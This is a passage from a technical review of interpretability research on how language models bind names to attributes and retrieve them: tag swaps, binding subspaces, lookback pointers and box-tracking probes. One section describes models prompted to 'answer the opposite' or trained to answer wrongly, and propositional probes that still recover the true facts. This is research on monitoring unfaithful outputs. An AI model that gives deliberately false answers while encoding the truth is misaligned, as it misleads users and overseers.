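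Feng and Steinhardt tested position independence by changing the positions that activations appeared to come from, without altering the activations themselves. This is possible because LLaMA applies position at every layer, when attention heads compare tokens, rather than storing it in the residual stream. They moved the two names past each other in small steps, then did the same with the countries. Moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving the countries made a country that appeared later slightly more probable whichever person the question was about, which is not the effect a change of pairing would have. To correct for this preference, they subtracted each answer's median log probability over all texts and questions, and their accuracy figures include this correction.

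### The swap

So far the patches replaced whole activations, which doesn't show that a tag is a separate vector added to the content. To test that, Feng and Steinhardt changed the tag alone. They could not observe a tag directly, because every activation also includes content, but they could estimate the difference between two tags. With randomly chosen countries, the average content is the same in first and second place, so it cancels:

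Δ_A = mean activation at the second country − mean activation at the first country = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

They estimated Δ_A from 500 samples, and estimated Δ_E for the names in the same way. The swap of the attribute tags is then

activation at "France" becomes activation at "France" + Δ_A

activation at "Thailand" becomes activation at "Thailand" − Δ_A

By the earlier formula, the activation at "France" becomes f_A(France) + b_A(0) + b_A(1) − b_A(0), which is f_A(France) + b_A(1). France keeps its content but now has Bob's tag, and Thailand has Alice's. This is a form of steering, but the size of the vector comes from the model's own averages rather than the experimenter's choice. The table gives the share of answers that match the original text. The last two columns give the results of the same swaps with random vectors of the same length.

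| Tags swapped | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | | |
| Attribute tags | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Entity tags | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A model that had lost the pairing would guess between the two capitals and score about 0.5. Scores near zero mean that it consistently gives the other person's capital.

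The most telling result is in the last row, where Feng and Steinhardt altered all four activations and accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. The tag account predicts a full recovery, because Alice and France now both have tag 1, Bob and Thailand both have tag 0, and only the match counts. If each single swap had instead pushed the model towards the wrong answer by some route unrelated to matching, adding a second set of vectors should have left the answers wrong or made them erratic. With only two pairs, two independent reversals would also cancel, so it helps that they repeated the single swaps with three pairs, moving each tag along to the next pair. On most tasks the answers moved with the tags.

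The model also uses the new pairing when it reasons. In a harder task for LLaMA-65B, the text names the country whose capital Elizabeth lives in, then adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on. The model has to name the color Elizabeth likes. Its answers matched the original text 73% and 79% of the time for the two people without intervention, 25% and 28% after a swap of attribute tags, and 71% and 77% after the double swap. If the attribute swap reversed the pairing perfectly and the model kept making mistakes at its usual rate, we would expect 27% and 21%, close to the observed 25% and 28%.

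Tags from one task also work in another. With three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the tag differences in the capitals task, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added differences estimated on the same task or on others. The capitals task's own differences restored accuracy to 88%. Differences from sentences such as "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 87%, so the tag cannot just mark that two words share a clause. Differences from a task about colored shapes gave 71%, and random ones gave 31%, close to the 33% expected by chance.

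A tag swap shows that matching tags determine which attribute the model retrieves for an entity, but not that the model stores a complete state of the described world. The tag links France to Alice, but the information that she lives there, rather than that she was born there, must come from elsewhere. The model could also leave the tagged words where they are and match them only when a question arrives, without assembling a list of who lives where. Consistent with this, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports that probes found no consistent record of all the boxes' contents at the final token in Llama-3.1-70B. Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text when its answers fit that text, but they explain in a footnote that this is only shorthand.

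### A task that doesn't use tags

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception. They listed the answer options of a multiple-choice question before the question, so the model had to link each letter to its option in advance. The base text had "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive", and the source text had the letters swapped. The model then read a film review and had to give the letter for the right option. LLaMA-30B could not do this task, so they used Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions.

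According to the tag account, the activation at "Negative" contains the word's content and tag 0 in both texts, so patching it should change nothing. But patching only the end of each option word and the following whitespace changed the letter almost every time, so the activations there must contain the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*. It resembles REMEDI, which writes an attribute into the activation at a person's name, and they suggest studying how the two are related. A successful tag swap on one task therefore doesn't guarantee that the same model uses tags on another.

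### Order of mention

In these texts the first pair always gets tag 0 and the second tag 1, so the tag might encode order of mention. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui looked for such an encoding in Llama2-7B in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024). Their texts list seven objects, each in its own lettered box, starting for example with coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and end with "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in that last phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. In the middle layers, the boxes were arranged along one direction by order of mention.

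Dai and colleagues then edited the activation x along this direction:

x becomes x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here B projects the activation onto the direction, v is the size of one step, β is the number of steps, and α scales the whole edit. When the list was coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch, meat, one step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone" and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps gave "map" again and four gave "string", skipping "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that answers repeat or get skipped because each place in the list occupies a range of values along the direction. They chose α and v, as in other steering experiments, but a vector computed from the average difference between first and later boxes had similar effects.

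Dai and colleagues separated order of mention from position in the text by putting filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, which moves every box to a later token without changing the order. Values along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler, which agrees with position independence. But the direction encoded order almost as well when the text didn't link the items, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The direction therefore encodes an ordering that the model uses to retrieve attributes, not a record of which object is in which box.

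Ordering also becomes unreliable in long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) patched the whole state at the last token, using source texts in which order, the queried word and the source text's own answer would each produce a different output. With 20 groups of entities, order determined Gemma-2-2B's answers at the beginning and end of the list but only about 20% of them in the middle, where the model relied more on the queried word and on a direct pointer to the answer. Tests with two or three pairs, where swaps work cleanly, are thus the most favorable case for tags.

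A single ordering is not enough either when a text gives several facts about each person. For example, a text might say "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", and then that Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin. The question gives the relation by example ("like Sean to Perm, Jose to?"). In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found that Llama3-8B-Instruct uses two coordinates for such texts, one for the person and one for the relation. The activations at the attributes form a grid, with one cell for each combination. When Dai and colleagues moved the activation at an attribute such as "Berlin" around the plane, the attribute's logit was highest inside its own cell and fell smoothly outside it. Disturbing activations within the plane sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions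 had little or no effect. The second coordinate encodes which relation holds between the person and the attribute, which is part of what a plain tag lacks.

Two other papers look for tags inside the attention heads that read them. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates order from word identity in the query and key vectors that the heads compare. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) shifts the tags there in Gemma-9B.

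### The binding subspace

The difference vectors from 2023 are enough to swap tags, but they don't show how a name's tag relates to its attribute's tag, so nobody could use them to tell which words belong together. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) looked for a matrix H that compares the two tags. If b_E(k) is the name's tag in pair k and b_A(j) is the attribute's tag in pair j, the product b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(j) should be large only when k = j.

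To find H, they first erased the pairing by moving both names' tags to their midpoint, and likewise the tags of both attributes. Then they pushed the names apart along a trial direction x and the attributes apart along a trial direction y:

first name: add ½Δ_E + x; second name: subtract ½Δ_E + x

first attribute: add ½Δ_A + y; second attribute: subtract ½Δ_A + y

Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the correct attribute over questions about both people. When x and y are zero, the model does no better than chance, so F is 0.5. Separating only the names' tags cannot raise F, because the attributes' tags are still identical. F can rise only if x and y match, so Feng and colleagues used the second derivative, H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF, which measures the effect of changing both together. They computed H for Tulu-2-13B from texts with two people and kept the 50 strongest of 5,120 dimensions, which they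 call the *binding subspace*.

They checked it by subspace patching within a single text, swapping the part of two names' activations that lies in the subspace. In texts with three people, this swapped the attributes of any two of them, even though H came from texts with two. Distributed alignment search (DAS), trained on the same kind of text, found subspaces that could swap the attributes of the first two people but not those of the second and third. Random subspaces of every size failed to swap the pairings without also swapping the names themselves.

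### Probes that output propositions

Feng and colleagues then used the subspace to build *propositional probes*, which output statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). Separate linear probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. The method then pairs each detected attribute with the name most similar to it within the binding subspace. The kind of attribute determines the relation, so a country always yields "lives in".

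The probes were trained on simple template sentences about two people, with six facts per text. Feng and colleagues tested them on similar texts, on short stories with the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly. To elicit wrong answers, they also put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text, or trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly. In the table, "all correct" is the share of texts for which all six statements were right, and "overlap" is the number of statements shared with the true set divided by the number in either set.

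| Text | Model's answers, all correct | Probes, all correct | Model's answers, overlap | Probes, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Story | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, "opposite" instruction | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Story, "opposite" instruction | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, "opposite" instruction | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
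| Spanish, trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

On ordinary texts, asking the model works at least as well as using the probes. The probes become useful when the model answers wrongly, because the "opposite" instruction barely affects them. Training the model to answer wrongly affects them somewhat, though, lowering the share of Spanish texts they get fully correct from 0.26 to 0.09. When a subspace found by DAS replaced the binding subspace, the probes got almost no text fully correct, so they depend on having the right subspace.

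Feng and colleagues conclude that a model may encode a text faithfully even when it answers unfaithfully. The comparison supports this for the information that can be decoded, but it involved no intervention, and they swapped tags while asking ordinary questions. A model that obeys the instruction "answer the opposite" might use the correct pairing to work out which answer to avoid, or it might ignore the pairing. Swapping the tags while giving this instruction would help distinguish these possibilities.

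Feng and colleagues also tested gender bias, with texts in which a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. Both the model's answers and the probes were less accurate when the text went against the stereotype, but the probes' accuracy fell much less. Feng and colleagues infer that bias affects how the model binds the words as well as how it answers. In the 2026 study by Dai and colleagues, a probe based on the grid was right for 95% of stereotypical texts and 94% of texts that went against the stereotype. Some of the bias in the earlier probes may therefore have come from the probes themselves, unless a difference between the models explains the results.

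Feng and colleagues acknowledge that, in texts with three people, their similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third, although patching the same subspace did exchange their attributes. The subspace probably includes some directions unrelated to binding or omits some that binding depends on.

### How tags emerge in training

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied why a network trained to predict words would develop tags. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences structured like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings each time.

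Li and Webb swapped tags at the query, the last word of the sequence. They averaged the activations there over sequences with a query about the first pair, and separately over those with a query about the second, then subtracted one average and added the other. They estimated the averages on half of the entities and tested the swap on the other half, so that the vectors could not work by encoding particular words. The swap made the network output the other pair's attribute in 100% of cases when the training data was varied, 23% when the vocabulary had only five tokens, and 44% when each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute.

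The architecture mattered much less, since a network without attention also reached 100%. But such a network has no separate activation for each word, so a swap in it is less specific than one in a transformer.

A further test is more informative because the base and source runs have the same correct answer. The source text is "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and the base text is "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". Both should continue with "friendly". If an attention head encodes that the query belongs to the first pair, patching its output from the source run into the base run should produce "tall", which is wrong for both texts. Li and Webb found this effect mainly in two heads of the first layer. Carrying over the word "friendly" could not have caused it. The result shows that varied pairings are enough to produce tags in small networks trained on a single task, but it doesn't show that large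 language models acquired their tags this way.

### Why patching works

Adding a tag to a content vector is enough only when each word has its own activation. If the model has to pack a whole sentence into one vector, the sum doesn't show which word had which tag. For example, if "cats" and "subject" are both (1, 0), and "dogs" and "object" are both (0, 1), adding all four gives (2, 2) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". A *tensor product representation*, an idea from cognitive science, instead multiplies the vector f for each word, or *filler*, by the vector r for its position, or *role*. The product f ⊗ r is a matrix with one entry for every pair of coordinates, and the sentence is represented by the sum of these matrices. With the same vectors, "cats chase dogs" gives a matrix with ones on the main diagonal, and "dogs chase cats" gives one with ones on the other diagonal.

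Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use this to explain why activation patching changes one thing and leaves the rest intact. Suppose an activation is approximately W(Σ f ⊗ r) + c, where W and c convert the matrix into the model's own coordinates. If the source text has a linguist as its subject where the base text has an actor, everything else cancels in the difference:

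h_s − h_b = W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject)

They fitted this formula to three models on sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", and used it to build patches with one run of the model instead of two. The effects matched those of ordinary patching almost exactly, with correlations of at least 0.9998 across layers and token positions. But all the sentences had the same structure, and the researchers supplied the roles themselves. The same cancellation would occur if the model had a separate, unstructured vector for "linguist as subject", so the match alone is not evidence for products over separate vectors.

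McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give evidence against that alternative in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They fitted such formulas to sentences in which "scientist" is never the subject, and the formulas still worked for sentences in which it is. If every combination had its own separate vector, there would be no basis for this result. They also edited roles directly, which is the counterpart of a tag swap when several words are packed into one vector. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object, and the network responded as if the lawyer were the clever one.

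## How the model retrieves the answer from a bound tag

Tag swaps show that the model chooses an entity's attribute by matching tags, but not how it then retrieves the word for that attribute. For example, a text might begin "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and end "Box F contains the". To complete it with "apple", the model has to move information from the start of the text to the last token, and only attention heads move information between tokens.

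A head does this in two steps. From the activation at its own token it computes a *query* vector q, and from the activation at each token s up to that point it computes a *key* vector k_s and a *value* vector v_s. The larger the dot product q · k_s, the more weight the head gives to token s. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights:

output = Σ (weight of s) × v_s

An earlier component can influence an attention head by changing its query, which changes which positions the head attends to, or by changing a value, which changes what the head copies.

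### Four groups of heads

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced this route in LLaMA-7B on the boxes task, using seven lettered boxes and no operations. The description names the object first ("The apple is in Box F") and the question names the box first ("Box F contains the"), so the model can't answer by finding the same phrase in the description. LLaMA-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly, against 14% expected by chance.

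They worked backwards from the answer with path patching. For each text, they made a noise text with random objects, labels and question. They then reran the original text, replacing only one head's direct contribution to the final logits with its contribution from the noise text. With p as the probability of the correct object, the head's score is

(p_patched − p_original) / p_original

If the probability of "apple" falls from 0.6 to 0.3, for example, the score is −0.5. The heads with the most negative scores formed the first group. Prakash and colleagues then patched the paths leading into that group, and repeated this for each new group until they reached the description. The table lists the four groups in the order that information flows through them.

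| Group | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | "F" in the description | Its own clause | Unclear |
| Position detectors | 20 | "F" in the question | "F" in the description | The object's position |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last token | "F" in the question | The object's position |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last token | "apple" | The object |

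The position transmitters act on the queries of the value fetchers, so they determine which token the value fetchers attend to. The word "apple" itself moves only once, directly from its own token to the last token. Until then, the circuit passes along only the object's position.

The 72 heads are about 7% of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and a few belong to more than one group. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average, accuracy stayed at 66%. Keeping random sets of the same size instead gave 0%. They left the rest of the network intact, including the parts of each layer that process one token at a time.

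The circuit is as accurate as the full model, but it doesn't fully explain how the model works. Without the position transmitters, the full model still got 23% right, while the circuit got 2%, so heads outside the circuit can do some of the same work. A larger circuit of 175 heads, found in a version of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic, scored 77% in the original LLaMA-7B. This is higher than the full model's score, probably because some of the heads left out of the circuit make the right answer less likely.

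Patching the heads' outputs from a source text into a base text tested what each group of heads passes on. In one base text, the document is in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In the source text, the book is in Box A, the cup in Box B and the computer in Box C. If the source question is about Box B and the patched heads carry the object, the answer in the base run should become "cup". If the source question is about Box C and the heads carry a position, the answer should become "cross", the third object in the base text. A third test used a question about Box Y to look for heads that carry the label. All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 5 of the 7 position transmitters and 14 of the 20 position detectors carried the position. The tests did not show what the structure readers carry, and removing them lowered the full model's accuracy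 only from 66% to 58%.

"Position" here seems to mean the order of the clauses. When the source text contained filler at the start, at the end or between object and box, patching the position transmitters still produced the object in the corresponding place 34% to 38% of the time, though this leaves most answers unexplained. The rate fell to 18%, close to chance, when the source text said that the object was *not* in the box, so the signal also depends on how the text relates the object to the box.

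The same heads do most of the retrieval in the versions trained on arithmetic, which get 82% right. Patching the value fetchers' outputs from those versions into the original model raised its accuracy to their level. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports the same four groups of heads in CodeLlama-13B, which partly reuses them when someone puts a new object into a box.

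### Pointers and addresses

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a more general pattern, which they call a *lookback*. It has four steps:

1. The model forms a reference to an item, such as "second drink".
2. One copy of the reference, the *address*, goes to the token that holds the content to be fetched, the *payload*.
3. Another copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token, such as the last token of the question.
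4. A head at the later token computes its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. The matching address gets the most weight, and the head copies the payload stored with it.

This arrangement suits a model that processes text from left to right. The question comes after the description, so leaving each item in place with an address is more efficient than sending every possible answer forward.

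In "Bob grabs a bottle and fills it with beer", the activation at "Bob" cannot contain "beer" because that word comes later. As *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out, the activation can still contain an address that a later token associates with beer. A probe's failure to find the drink at "Bob" is therefore no evidence that the model doesn't use that activation to retrieve it.

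### Stories about who knows what

Prakash and colleagues tested for lookbacks in short stories. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what one character believes a container holds. According to the instructions, characters know only about actions they performed or could observe, so the right answer is "coffee" for Carla and the cup, and "unknown" for Bob and the cup. A second version of the stories also states who can observe whom. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right about 95% of the time on the first version and 92% on the second.

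These beliefs are Bob's and Carla's, not the model's. In the text, the cup holds coffee, and "unknown" is correct only because Bob did not see it. The experiments examine how the model works out what a character would know. They don't show whether the model itself believes the cup holds coffee. When the question is about the character who filled the container, asking what that character believes gives the same answer as asking what the container holds.

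The hypothesised causal model starts by numbering characters, containers and drinks by order of mention. Bob, the bottle and beer are each number 1 of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each number 2. Two lookbacks follow:

- In the *binding lookback*, the token "coffee" holds the address (character 2, container 2) and the payload "drink 2". A question about Carla and the cup creates the pointer (character 2, container 2), which matches this address and fetches "drink 2".
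- In the *answer lookback*, "drink 2" becomes the pointer. It matches an address at the same token and fetches the word "coffee".

A question about Bob and the cup creates the pointer (character 1, container 2), which matches neither address.

### Telling a pointer from an answer

Under this account, the last token should hold a pointer for some layers before it holds a word. To test that, Prakash and colleagues patched the activation at the colon that ends the prompt. For example, the base text could be the story above, with a question about Carla and the cup. The source text has the same question, but Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and then Bob fills his bottle with water. The correct answer is "coffee" in the base run and "tea" in the source run. The patch's effect on the base run's answer depends on what the activation at the colon contains.

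| Content of the patched activation | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The word "tea" | tea |
| A pointer to the first drink | beer |
| A pointer to whatever Carla put in the cup | coffee |
| Nothing relevant to the answer | coffee |

Patches after layer 56 produced the source run's answer ("tea" here) in all 80 cases tested, an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Patches between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced the other drink in the base text ("beer"). The model must therefore retrieve the answer between layers 52 and 56.

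"Beer" is the informative answer because it isn't correct in either run. The source text doesn't mention beer, so the patch could not have brought the word in. The base text does mention it, but a question about Carla's cup would not lead the model to output it without the patch. The patched activation must have directed later layers to a particular place in the base text, where they retrieved the word. This pointer was not based on the names "Carla" and "cup", since that would have led back to "coffee".

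With only two drinks, though, a patch that only made "coffee" less likely might also produce "beer". A replication with three characters, containers and drinks removes most of this doubt. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same pattern in that replication, but the models weren't reliable enough to run a similar test on three-character stories with visibility statements. Prakash and colleagues also repeated the main patches in a learned subspace and got the same results.

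They tested the binding lookback by replacing activations at the words for the drinks, using a source text that tells the same two events in reverse order. Each drink in the base run received its own activation from the source run, so "beer" stayed "beer" but got the numbers of the second event. The answer to the question about Carla changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably between layers 33 and 38.

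Another test changed the numbers at the characters and containers. This changed the answer between layers 20 and 34, but only when the experimenters held the drinks' activations fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer both changed and still matched, so the answer stayed the same. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairing in a similar way.

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct gave similar results, as did Llama-3-70B-Instruct on stories from BigToM, an existing test of reasoning about beliefs. The pointer appeared in nearly the same layers for the BigToM stories but in a different subspace, so a direction found on one set of stories may not work on another. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a pointer in a model that answers questions about images. Patching it at the colon was most effective at layer 24, where it worked in 78.6% of cases.

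### When one character can see another

A character's knowledge of other people's actions matters more in the stories that say who can observe whom. If Carla cannot observe Bob, the right answer about Carla and the bottle is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues patched in activations from a story in which one character can observe the other, and checked whether the model then named the drink instead of answering "unknown".

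Patching the sentence about visibility worked between layers 10 and 23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, patching worked only when applied to both sets of tokens. The proposed explanation is a third lookback, in which the visibility sentence holds an address and the later tokens hold a pointer, so changing only one creates a mismatch.

This is weaker evidence than the "beer" result. Ordinary copying from the sentence to the later tokens, spread over several layers, could leave a similar gap. Patching both sets of tokens also replaces nearly everything after the story, so its success is less surprising. Blocking attention between sentences suggests that this lookback fetches the number of the observed character, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

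### Three ways to find the same word

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models combine three ways of pointing at an item. *Positional* retrieval uses order of mention, meaning the group's place in the list, such as "the second pair". *Lexical* retrieval uses the word in the question, such as "the pair with Ann". *Reflexive* retrieval uses a pointer to the answer's own token.

Normally all three lead to the same word, so the experiment uses pairs of texts in which they lead to different words. The base text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim. The source text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. Patching the last token's activations from the source run into the base run can then produce any of four answers.

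| Retrieval | The patched activation points to | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The token "pie" | pie |
| No effect of the patch | | tea |

"Pie" is ambiguous because it is also the source run's answer, so the patch might have copied the word itself. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source text so that Ann loves cod, which the base text never mentions. A patch that copies the word should still produce "cod", but one that copies a pointer should not, because the base text contains no "cod" to retrieve. Patching at the last layer before retrieval did not produce "cod". Patching one layer later did, so the model can output a word missing from the base text. The earlier activation therefore held a pointer.

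A question such as "Who loves pie?" requires reflexive retrieval. "Ann" comes before "pie" in the text, so the activation at "Ann" cannot contain the word "pie", which a lexical search would need to match. But the activation at "pie" can contain a pointer back to "Ann", which the model can retrieve to answer the question. In line with this, Gemma-2-2B relied more on reflexive retrieval when the answer came first in its group, and more on lexical retrieval when the answer came last.

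### How the mixture changes

When positional retrieval misses, as it often does in the middle of a long list, the model tends to choose a neighboring group, as if its positional information were only approximate. The problem gets worse as the number of groups rises from 3 to 20. Longer lists also mean longer texts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler to the length of the longest. The pattern barely changed, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, lexical retrieval weakened, and positional information nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

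They then tried to predict the model's output from a simple formula. Suppose the patch points to group P by position, group L by the word in the question and group R by the direct pointer. The predicted score of group i is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = L] + w_ref · [i = R]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so lexical and reflexive retrieval each favor a single group. N is a bell curve centered on P, so positional retrieval can also favor the neighboring groups. The curve's width σ depends on P, and the weights w_lex and w_ref can differ for each place in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to 70% of the 8,000 combinations of P, L and R in a list of 20 groups, and kept the rest for validation and testing.

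The table gives the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities in Gemma-2-2B, where 1 means identical. Each group named a person, a kind of music and an instrument, and the columns show which of the three the question asked for.

| Prediction from | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of retrieval | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but position favors only one group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
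| Lexical and reflexive | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional and reflexive | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Positional and lexical | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, favoring one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Order of mention alone, the usual account before this work, predicts the model's answers slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely. The full formula matches almost perfectly, but it predicts averages over 150 patched runs for each combination, so it is less reliable for any single answer. The patches also force the three kinds of retrieval to disagree. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional pointer agree with the lexical or the reflexive one, the model consistently chose the group they shared. So in ordinary text, the lexical and reflexive pointers can compensate for an imprecise positional one.

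The attention heads also use separate components for order and word identity. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds that order takes up two or three dimensions of the space in which heads compare queries with keys, and word identity takes up nine or ten. Swapping either the order or the word-identity component of two boxes' keys moved some attention from the correct box to the other one. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

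### Differences between models

*Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models and 29 tasks and found that the mix of positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval depends on how a model encodes position. Positional retrieval had the largest share in all 13 models that encode position the same way in every layer. In the other nine, which vary the encoding across layers, lexical or reflexive retrieval had the largest share. Among the patched runs that one of the three mechanisms explained, positional retrieval accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma-4 model.

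Those models also differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra compared small networks that differed only in attention and position encoding. In one type, only the layers that attend to nearby tokens encoded position. Positional retrieval explained 10.0% of patched runs in this type, compared with 17.6% in the standard type. A probe for an item's place in the list scored 82.7% in this type and 94.8% in the standard type, while a probe for the object paired with each box scored about 99% in both.

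The difference in retrieval may affect which tasks the networks do well. When a text gave several values for one key and the network had to list them all, the type with less positional retrieval scored 80.8% and the standard type 35.0%. When the network had to pick one key from four similar ones that shared two of their four words, the less positional type scored 57.4% and the standard type 84.6%. A network that relies on the words themselves should have more trouble with keys that look alike, so this result fits. But Enouen and Galhotra did not patch the networks during these tests, so they did not show that the kind of retrieval caused the errors.

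## What happens when the described state changes

Each text in the retrieval experiments describes a fixed situation, and the model only has to find the right word in the text. Suppose instead that a text puts the pear in Box 0, the lamp in Box 1, and the jar and the coin in Box 2, then continues: "Put the hat into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2. Move the pear in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the". The answer is the lamp, the hat and the pear, but no single sentence lists all three.

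A model could get there in two ways:

- **Running updates.** After each sentence, the model works out the new contents of the boxes and keeps them in its activations. The list for Box 1 exists before anyone asks for it.
- **Query-time assembly.** The model leaves the content of each sentence where it is, and collects whatever concerns Box 1 once the question arrives.

Running updates and query-time assembly give the same answer, but only running updates produce an up-to-date record of Box 1 that an experimenter can replace. With query-time assembly, an edit has to target the sentence that described the change.

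### Looking for a running record

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues used the boxes task, with 100 possible objects, to look for a running record of entity states. Most of their results come from CodeLlama-13B, but they repeated many of the tests on Llama-3.1-70B and some on the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

Linear probes were trained on the activation at the final "the", with a separate probe for each object. One set, the *global* probes, predicted which of the seven boxes the object was in, if any. Another set, the *local* probes, predicted only whether it was in the box named in the question. On objects mentioned in the text, the global probes scored below 0.3 in every layer of CodeLlama-13B, where chance is about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. A third set could identify which objects the text had mentioned.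 So the last token carries information about every object, but the probes could not decode which box each object was in, only whether it was in the box named in the question. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The figure of 0.9 slightly overstates how well the probes work. Most of the mentioned objects are outside the queried box, so a probe that always output "no" would also score well. The local probes identified 63% of the objects in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they placed in the box were actually in it.

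The models might instead keep a running record at the box labels, storing an updated list of a box's contents at its label whenever an operation affects it. Tang and colleagues also trained probes at these labels. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%.

Probes for earlier states of Box 1 did best in about the same layers as probes for its final state, and did worse overall. This is what one would expect if the model processes all the relevant sentences at once. If it instead started from the box's opening contents at the last token and applied the operations one after another, layer by layer, earlier states should be easiest to decode in earlier layers.

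### What the probes could miss

These are negative results, and there are three ways in which a running record could have escaped them.

The probes could have missed a list stored in the middle layers at the box labels, because they tested only the last layer there. Activations in the last layer mainly serve to predict the next token, which is usually a full stop after a box label in these sentences.

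It could also be in a format that linear probes cannot read. A stronger decoder wouldn't settle this, because it might work out the state from the words itself. Liu's decoder for object locations did just as well, at 98.5%, when it got only the input vectors for each sentence's words, before any layer of Qwen2.5-7B had processed them.

Finally, the models often got the task wrong. The probes were run on texts without worked examples, where CodeLlama-13B listed the exact contents of a non-empty box between 2% and 29% of the time, depending on the number of operations on that box. Llama-3.1-70B did so between 26% and 56% of the time, but between 57% and 91% after two worked examples. Perhaps its internal record of the boxes is also better when examples make the task clear. The comparison of earlier and final states avoids part of this problem because it used only texts that the model answered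 correctly.

The probe results are good evidence against a complete, linearly decodable record at the end of the text, but weaker evidence against a record scattered over many tokens. Interventions on the individual operations provide clearer evidence.

### Adding an object

When a sentence puts a new object into a box, CodeLlama-13B retrieves that object using some of the same attention heads it uses for objects in the opening description. The heads that bind an object to its box are mostly different in the two cases, but Tang and colleagues could swap the two sets with little loss. The model also represents position information for both kinds of object in nearly the same subspace.

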